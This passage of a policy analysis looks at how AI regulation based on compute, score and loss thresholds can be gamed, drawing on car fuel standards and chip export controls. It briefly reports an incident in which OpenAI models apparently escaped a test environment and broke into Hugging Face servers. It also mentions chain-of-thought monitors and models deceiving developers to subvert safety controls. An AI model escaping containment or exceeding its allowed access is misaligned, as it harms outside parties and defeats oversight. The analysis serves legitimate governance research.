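A firm whose best possible model would score 153 would earn $1,490 million by releasing it, which is $1,530 million minus the $40 million compliance cost. If the firm weakens the model to just under the threshold of 150, it earns about $1,500 million, or $10 million more. A firm that could reach 156 would earn $1,520 million after compliance, so it releases its best model. At 154, the two choices earn the same. A firm earns more by weakening its model if the model would score above the threshold by less than the compliance cost divided by the value of a point, here 40 ÷ 10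 = 4 points.

If many firms face this choice, a chart of their scores will show a cluster of models just under 150, almost none between 150 and 154, and the usual number above 154. Economists call the cluster bunching. So far no firm has gamed the threshold, because the models under it really are weaker. The public loses up to 4 points of useful ability per model but also avoids any danger those points would have brought.

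A firm may also be able to lower its reported score without lowering the real one. Suppose that hiding each point costs $2 million in engineering and lost convenience. Hiding then costs less than compliance for any firm up to 20 points above the threshold, five times the earlier range, and the models keep all their abilities. But if an inspector catches a quarter of the firms that hide points and fines each $100 million, hiding also carries an expected penalty of $25 million.

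| Points above the line | Comply | Really weaken the model | Hide, no inspection | Hide, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $40m | $20m | $4m | $29m |
| 5 | $40m | $50m | $10m | $35m |
| 15 | $40m | $150m | $30m | $55m |

Without inspection, all three firms hide. With inspection, the firm 2 points above the line weakens its model, the firm 5 points above still hides, and the firm 15 points above complies. Doubling the fine would make hiding unprofitable for all three. Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, and it works best on the firms furthest above the line because they have the most points to hide.

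Lawmakers can also make the compliance cost rise gradually instead of all at once. If it rose by $5 million a point until it reached $40 million, each extra point would still earn the firm more than it cost, and no firm would have a reason to weaken its model. This works for duties that can be increased in steps, such as the amount of testing, but not for duties such as registering with an agency.

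### Bunching in the car market

Carmakers supply the best evidence that firms behave like this. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight rises. Under the standard with a 2010 target year, a car just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while a car at 1,520 kilograms had a target of only 10.5. Each manufacturer had to meet the average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step lowered the average it had to meet.

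Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the car models on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kilogram weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the bands at the steps. The curve estimates how many cars would have been at each step if reaching that weight had brought no regulatory advantage. They then raised the curve at weights below each step to account for the cars that had moved up from there.

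At 1,520 kilograms, there were 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted, an excess of about 285. For ordinary cars under the older standard, the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 8.5 across the steps. In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the bunching moved to the new steps, which makes it less likely that engineers had chosen 1,520 kilograms for some other reason.

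Ito and Sallee estimate that about 10 per cent of the vehicles had gained weight in response to the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. The manufacturers did this without falsifying anything, but the added weight worked against the purpose of the standard, since heavier cars use more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to everyone outside them. Using a value of $9.3 million per life, Ito and Sallee put the cost of the added risk of death at about $2,000 for each affected car, or roughly $1 billion a year. The annual figure is rough because it treats 10 per cent of the versions on offer as 10 per cent of the cars sold. The estimate of the weight gain is cautious because it assumes that no car moved up by more than one step.

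American rules produced the same behaviour with a different measure, fuel economy. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studied the Gas Guzzler Tax, a federal tax on cars with poor fuel economy that falls in steps as the rating improves, and the fuel-economy labels that US law requires on new cars. Under both, carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify for the better treatment. The labels don't affect a manufacturer's tax, so better publicity alone can be enough to produce bunching at a threshold. These incentives at least supported the goal of saving fuel, because a car burned slightly less if the improvement behind its rating was real.

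Firms do not always respond to a size threshold by staying under it. Ito and Sallee cite research in which livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit for federal rules. They also cite research on the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms, that found no evidence of firms staying small to avoid regulation. Firms moved to counties where the rules did not apply, apparently because moving was easier. An AI company may likewise find it easier to keep a model out of a jurisdiction than to redesign it.

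Bunching will also be much harder to prove for AI models than for cars. The Japanese study covered more than a thousand vehicle versions a year. Developers train few models near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, so three or four just under a threshold could easily be chance.

### Chips built to fit an export rule

A case closer to AI involves the chips used to train AI models. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower interconnects.

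CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this was legal. It was also gaming, because the measured value had dropped much further than the capability the rule was meant to withhold. BIS believed that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The slower links did hinder Chinese customers somewhat, because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results.

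BIS changed the formula a year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped interconnect speed and kept arithmetic speed, which it called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92.

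BIS added the density test because buyers could have assembled a powerful cluster from many weaker chips. A plain TPP limit of 1,600 would have covered those chips, but it would also have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from older ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a full licence. A chip with the same performance and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5.0, which put it in a lighter category with an expedited licence for China. At 700 square millimetres, the density is 2.9, and the chip needed no licence under these tests.

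A designer could therefore still avoid needing a licence by making the chip bigger, and CSET notes that the area includes on-chip memory, so the extra space can be put to use. But silicon is expensive, and a faster chip had to be larger still. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 had to cover about 750 square millimetres to need no licence, and one just under 4,800 had to cover about 3,000. The rule also adds up the performance of everything on one circuit board, so a manufacturer gains nothing by splitting a chip into several smaller ones on the same board.

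The current rules are looser about some sales and tighter about rentals. Since January 2026, BIS (2026) has reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts Nvidia's H200 at 15,832 TPP and AMD's MI325X at 20,800, which is 200 under the limit. A product just under a limit is evidence of gaming only if the limit came first. Here, both chips already existed, and BIS named them as examples of what the new limits would admit.

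A licence did not guarantee a sale either. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, where Beijing has restricted imports to favour domestic chips.

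The export controls counted chips that crossed a border, but they were meant to limit access to computing power, which companies could also rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers of advanced chips as Chinese companies that could not buy the chips apparently rented time on them in data centres abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this, an interpretation that many of the companies involved will not have expected.

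A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to a company based in China or another listed country. Data centres that share resources or workloads count as one, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not avoid the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That many chips, working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for a model.

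A customer could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. It would have more computing power than the rule is meant to allow, but could not easily combine the chips in one large training run, because doing so would link the sites.

### Does gaming make a measure useless?

A measure that developers can game is not necessarily useless, though people often infer that it is. The inference assumes that developers can change the number without changing the danger, that doing so costs less than complying, that most of them will therefore do it, and that the number then has no value to the regulator. Any of these assumptions can be false.

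Sometimes the only practical way to lower the measured number is to lower the danger. A toymaker passes a properly run laboratory test for lead by using less lead, and a developer that halves its training compute without compensating gets a weaker model. A company can lower the number without lowering the danger only to the extent that it has a substitute for what is measured. That substitute may be partial, as when a customer rents many small clusters instead of a large one but cannot train on them together.

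The cost of gaming matters just as much. In the worked example, a one-in-four chance of a $100 million fine was enough to make the firm that was 15 points above the line comply. The Japanese carmakers could legally add weight, but about 90 per cent of the vehicles showed no sign of it, presumably because the extra weight would have cost more than the easier target was worth.

Gaming by a few firms can still do great damage if those firms have the most dangerous products. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which pushing it further does harm. The paper proves that the form depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal, known as the tail of the gap's distribution.

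Suppose a regulator exempts the models with the lowest danger scores out of 100. If scores are never wrong by more than 5 points, the exempt models will all be fairly safe. Now suppose one developer has hidden 60 points, so that a model with a true danger of 90 scores 30, lower than any other. If the regulator exempts the ten lowest scorers, one of the ten is highly dangerous. If it becomes stricter and exempts only the lowest scorer, the one exempt model is the most dangerous. The size of the largest possible deception therefore matters, as well as how common deception might be.

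Even a badly gamed measure may be better than the alternative. In Ito and Sallee's simulation, when manufacturers could not trade compliance credits, Japan's weight-based standard was more efficient than a single standard for all cars, because the benefit of spreading compliance costs more evenly outweighed the distortion in weight. A single standard with trading avoids that distortion and spreads the costs more evenly still. The gaming was therefore a good reason to adopt a single standard with trading, but a poor reason to drop weight without allowing trading.

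Manheim suggests making a measure harder to game by keeping it secret, choosing at random what to check, combining several measures, or settling on the measure after people have acted. He also recommends imagining how people will exploit a rule before adopting it. Each method has a drawback. Secrecy, as with the classified cyber test, also stops honest developers from preparing. Combining measures helps only if a firm must stay under every limit to avoid the rule. The 2022 chip rule used two measures but exempted any chip that stayed under either limit, so Nvidia needed to lower only the link speed.

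Fixing the chip controls also required a regulator with the power to change them. BIS took a year to respond to Nvidia's redesign, and part of its response was to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 for the densest chips. The FRONTIER Act would not allow a similar fix for AI models, because its Under Secretary could only raise the compute threshold.

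## Training compute as the measure

The number of operations needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability has been falling fast, so a compute threshold that can only rise suits the field poorly. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which the American laws begin to apply. The researchers who argued for compute thresholds expected some of this, and they never meant regulators to rely heavily on compute alone.

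### Estimating training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

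For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost twice the EU's threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. To keep a model of this size under 10²⁵, the developer would have to cut the training text to about 8.3 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion.

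The other method is to calculate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 24 weeks for the run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A data-centre operator can do this calculation without knowing anything about the model.

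### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler consider compute the most suitable current metric for identifying general-purpose models that warrant regulatory attention. Models trained with more compute predict text better, following regular patterns called scaling laws, and models that predict text better can usually do more, including more harm. Compute is also easy to calculate and can be estimated early, and outsiders can check it without learning any secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to get around, because using less compute with the same design and training method produces a weaker model.

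Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, including Heim, make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. They propose using the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it.

Both papers therefore propose only a limited use for the compute threshold. A developer that crosses it would tell the regulator and test the model, and the test results would help decide which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. They would accept precautions based on compute alone if the regulator could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

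When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, a harmless model that crosses it causes little trouble, because later tests will show that it is harmless and the developer will have lost only some time and money. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold is a more serious problem, because nobody has to test it and the later stages cannot correct the mistake. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it. Every technique that gets more ability out of fewer operations makes that harder.

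### Counting and checking

Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. The choice of method can determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. They argue that the details matter little while the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, which is right for models far from the threshold.

The number of operations in a training run depends partly on the number format. The US chip rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value, while California's law counts integer or floating-point operations, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. Most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The same chips working for the same number of weeks could therefore perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit format or 1.6 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit format, and only the second total exceeds California's threshold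 of 10²⁶.

Estimates by people without access to the chip records can be much further off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained one series of its models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he changed his assumptions about the number format, the amount of text and how much of the chips' capacity was used, to fit a total about a quarter as large. He explained the revision in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

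A developer can also estimate compute before training, but only for the training it has planned. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining some of their existing models. Updates could push a model released at 8 × 10²⁵ operations past 10²⁶ several months later, when customers already depend on it.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about 31 months, which is the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

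It is uncertain how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 25 months. Estimates also depend on which model they start from. Many people believe that xAI trained Grok 3 with a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and later developers could match a model like that with far less. Estimates that start from such models show faster progress than those that follow only the most efficient developers. The faster figure may be the relevant one for a legal threshold, because the threshold has to cover whoever reaches the ability next, however inefficient the first developer was.

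Heim and Koessler describe algorithmic progress as incremental improvement in technique rather than circumvention, and they expect it to weaken the threshold gradually. That is fair, but legal thresholds are also updated gradually. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, and at the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 36 in that time.

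The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have crossed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. But a fixed threshold already misses more dangerous models as they come to need less compute, and raising it would exempt still more.

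### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan of Anthropic wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, many of them considerably fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, his colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, which matters legally because California counts it too.

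The disclosure probably does not take Anthropic outside California's SB 53. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's claim covered only "most" models, and Nesov reckons that the Mythos and Fable models used more. If he is right, Anthropic must still publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so the company could legally release its smaller models without one, including some that advanced the frontier. A rival that reached the same abilities without training a model above the threshold would have no duties under the law. In Europe, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is still at nine times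 the threshold.

McCandlish also thought the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs may miss capable models if used alone, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He pointed out that his company, Anthropic, had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

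He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the incident outside regulation. Compute may not have been the only reason. SB 53's reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert safety controls. Even if the main model had been far above the threshold, lawyers could have argued about whether breaking into another company's servers qualified.

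The figures are a bigger problem for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would have developers publish their algorithmic advances and assumes that inspectors are watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many more clusters are big enough. Nesov is less alarmed. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the newest methods need about a third as many, so a model of that strength would still take about 10²⁶. Both could be right, because Nesov's figures are for the strongest models of 2026, and at the sixfold annual rate the compute needed to match them would fall tenfold in about 15 months.

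### What the legal counts include

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up between 90 and 99 per cent of all training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind. A law could then measure training compute by adding up the operations, with little risk of error. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world were relying on growth in pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods. How well a law covers those methods depends partly on which operations it counts.

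| Computation | Biden's order (revoked) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Not counted | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Not counted | Arguable | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Not counted | Arguable | Not mentioned |
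| Running the finished model | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The two arguable entries come from the wording of the Act's Recital 111, which covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment and, if read broadly, could include almost anything.

**Reinforcement learning.** All three regimes count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, and an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was probably the same model with extra training. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer. The extra training probably took less than a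 tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and Epoch AI expects that the same amount of additional pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the count should exclude training done after pretraining, because the scaling laws describe only pretraining, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model too many times to keep re-measuring it. The 1 per cent figure is now out of date. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. Counting only pretraining would now give developers a reason to move compute from pretraining to reasoning training.

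In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which token came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other token, so the student learns more from each example. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta made its smaller Llama 4 models in a similar way from the larger Behemoth.

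How much compute a student model used depends heavily on the counting rule. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, generates 1 trillion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A student with 100 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and 14 trillion others, which takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If a law counts only the student's own training, the student is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If it also counts generating the text, as the EU does for synthetic data, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the student is just above. If it counts the teacher's training too, the total is over 3 × 10²⁶.

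**Synthetic data.** Generating text with other models now takes up a large share of some compute budgets. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much compute as the entire pretraining budget, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the text. Newer methods are harder to classify. Kimi K2's developers, for example, had models produce whole practice environments for the Chinese model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI doubts that the present rules capture such work neatly.

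**Computation at run time.** A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. These operations count towards the threshold if the developer uses the answer for reinforcement learning, but not if the answer goes to a customer. The counts also leave out tools. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, whose tools make a Claude model much better at programming.

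### How developers can stay under the line

Most techniques that lower a model's counted compute save money, so developers would use them anyway. A developer can also use the same techniques to avoid a regulatory duty.

| Practice | Ordinary reason | What would suggest gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Using better algorithms | Cheaper training | Nothing; the saving is real |
| Training a student on a larger model's outputs | The student is cheap to run | The developer picks the student's budget to land just under the line and recovers the lost ability from the teacher |
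| Building one product from several specialist models | Each part is cheaper to run and update | Each part is just under the line and has no use alone |
| Dividing the training between two firms | Many firms adapt models they did not build | The firms agreed on the division before training began |
| Leaving out operations that the law counts | None | This is false reporting |

One way to judge whether a developer is gaming a compute threshold is to ask whether it would have done the same thing without the threshold. Developers would plainly adopt better algorithms anyway. The answer is less clear for a company that trains four models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and sells them as a single assistant. The total of 2.4 × 10²⁶ is over the American threshold, but each model is under it. Sending a legal question to one model and a programming question to another is sensible engineering, and the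 company's internal emails might be the only evidence of any other motive.

When firms split the work, it can be unclear which of them trained the model. Suppose one firm pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, although neither firm performed that many. Under SB 53, the total includes modifications a developer makes to an existing model, so the second firm probably has to add the original run to its own. It may not know the original figure, since developers usually keep it secret. The EU has a separate rule for modified models, which depends on whether the new training used more than a third of the original compute.

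Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, gives developers the most room to avoid a compute threshold. If a developer owns the teacher and trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, the American laws already cover the developer, although not the student. If someone else owns the teacher, the student's developer may fall outside the laws. That developer can buy the teacher's answers or download a teacher whose parameters are public. Heim and Koessler's claim that compute is hard to circumvent depends on the training method staying the same, and distillation changes it.

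Whatever the motive, nearly all of this leaves the regulator with a capable model that nobody has to test. A rule against gaming would cover only the cases where someone could prove intent, while changing what the threshold measures, or where it is set, would cover the honest cases as well.

### Lower thresholds, moving thresholds and better counts

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic recommends. On the sixfold estimate, a single cut of this size would delay the problem by about 15 months. A threshold that fell sixfold every year would keep pace, but it would soon cover small developers it was meant to exempt. A compute threshold can exempt them and still catch dangerous models only while those models are expensive to train. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that cheaper hardware and better algorithms together would cut the cost of training to any given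 capability about a thousandfold in five years. A model that costs $100 million today would then cost $100,000, which many university departments could afford.

Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold. The models above it may prove safer than people feared, or society may get better at withstanding attacks. They conclude that it is not obvious whether a threshold should go up or down, which is an argument for giving a regulator the power to do either.

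Better counting rules would help against some gaming techniques. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. This would have addressed some cases where firms split training between them.

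Distillation is harder to address by changing which operations count. Adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would put a small translation model for a phone in the same class as its teacher. Adding only the operations the teacher used to generate the student's training text would usually barely change the total. A law could count the teacher's training run in full only when the student nearly matches the teacher, but someone would then have to test the student, and counting operations was meant to avoid early tests.

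Another possible measure is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler agree that this is a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure. A regulator would need to know how efficient each company's methods are, and companies guard those methods closely.

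### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of trying to identify dangerous models. They point out that today's AI systems often combine several models with other software, so the risk no longer comes from any single model. A definition based on a model's characteristics also becomes outdated quickly, and they doubt that an agency could easily keep it current. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for product-by-product rules.

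Several of the problems above then disappear. A large company would have the same duties whether it sold one model or four, and whether it improved them through pretraining, reinforcement learning or distillation from its own larger model. The rules could also cover a model used only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. California's government seems to be moving in this direction. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a November 2026 state report proposing that major developers meet mandatory safety standards throughout development and that licensed outside organisations check them. The proposals would need legislation.

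A rule for large companies would exempt small developers, even though a company with 40 employees can train a model that is very good at breaking into computers. How serious this gap is depends on who develops a dangerous ability first. As long as the best models need the largest budgets, a large company will usually be first, and the government can learn from its tests what smaller companies may soon be able to do. That gives the government time to prepare, for example by having software flaws repaired. But the rule would still exempt a small company that has a distilled copy a year later, and the thousandfold fall in costs that CNAS projected would make such companies common.

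A law can combine a compute threshold with a revenue test, and its coverage depends on whether a company must meet both or only one. SB 53 applies its full duties only to companies that meet both. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold. A company with a billion dollars in revenue and an excellent model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore avoids the full duties, unless it has also trained a model above the threshold. If either test were enough, the law would cover that company because of its revenue, and a compute threshold of 10²⁵ would cover the company with 40 employees. Such a law would also cover large companies whose models are harmless, and it would still miss a small firm that distilled its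 model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

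## Pretraining loss as the measure

A compute threshold misses a model whose developer has found a way to train it with less compute. A threshold on pretraining loss could catch that model, because loss measures how well pretraining worked, not how many operations it took. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December that loss misses much of what makes recent models capable and that developers could easily manipulate it.

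### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token a probability of 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.54 and the perplexity to 1.71.

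OpenAI publishes the loss under the name log-perplexity, because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in capability. On OpenAI's figures, the loss fell from 0.99 for the first ChatGPT to 0.76 for a model that solves open problems in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

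### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI matches each level of loss with the abilities the company saw, or expects to see, at that level.

| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
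| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | New and transformative, but of an unknown kind |

Pachocki worries about AI getting good at pretraining research. Mathematics changed suddenly once OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, and he thinks pretraining research could similarly see many advances in a short time, as soon as 2027. AI would also speed up work on monitoring, but probably not enough to keep up with those advances.

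He therefore wants a common first limit that developers would not cross until monitoring reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be, though the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious candidate because he expects new abilities there. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits that would rise as safety improved. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they set no number, deadline or arbiter and gave the government no role.

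Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself:

- Companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

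The last of these would make it hard to space the limits. No model can predict code perfectly, because a programmer often has several equally good ways to write the next line. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.40, the same step removes only 22 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss, so limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger leaps.

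### Kaplan's comparison

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase a model's abilities without changing the loss. He compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures.

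| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

This evidence is good and does not depend much on Anthropic's scoring method. Epoch AI publishes a similar index, on which o1 scores 142.67 and o3 scores 147.06. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of the difference comes from letting reasoning models compute for longer when they run, which pretraining loss also doesn't measure.

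A supporter of a loss limit could reply that GPT-4.5 had not yet had the training that turned a model like GPT-4o into o3. With that training it might have overtaken o3, so stopping it beforehand could have been right. We cannot tell from the published scores whether it would have done so. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and many people found it disappointing. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for its successor, GPT-5.

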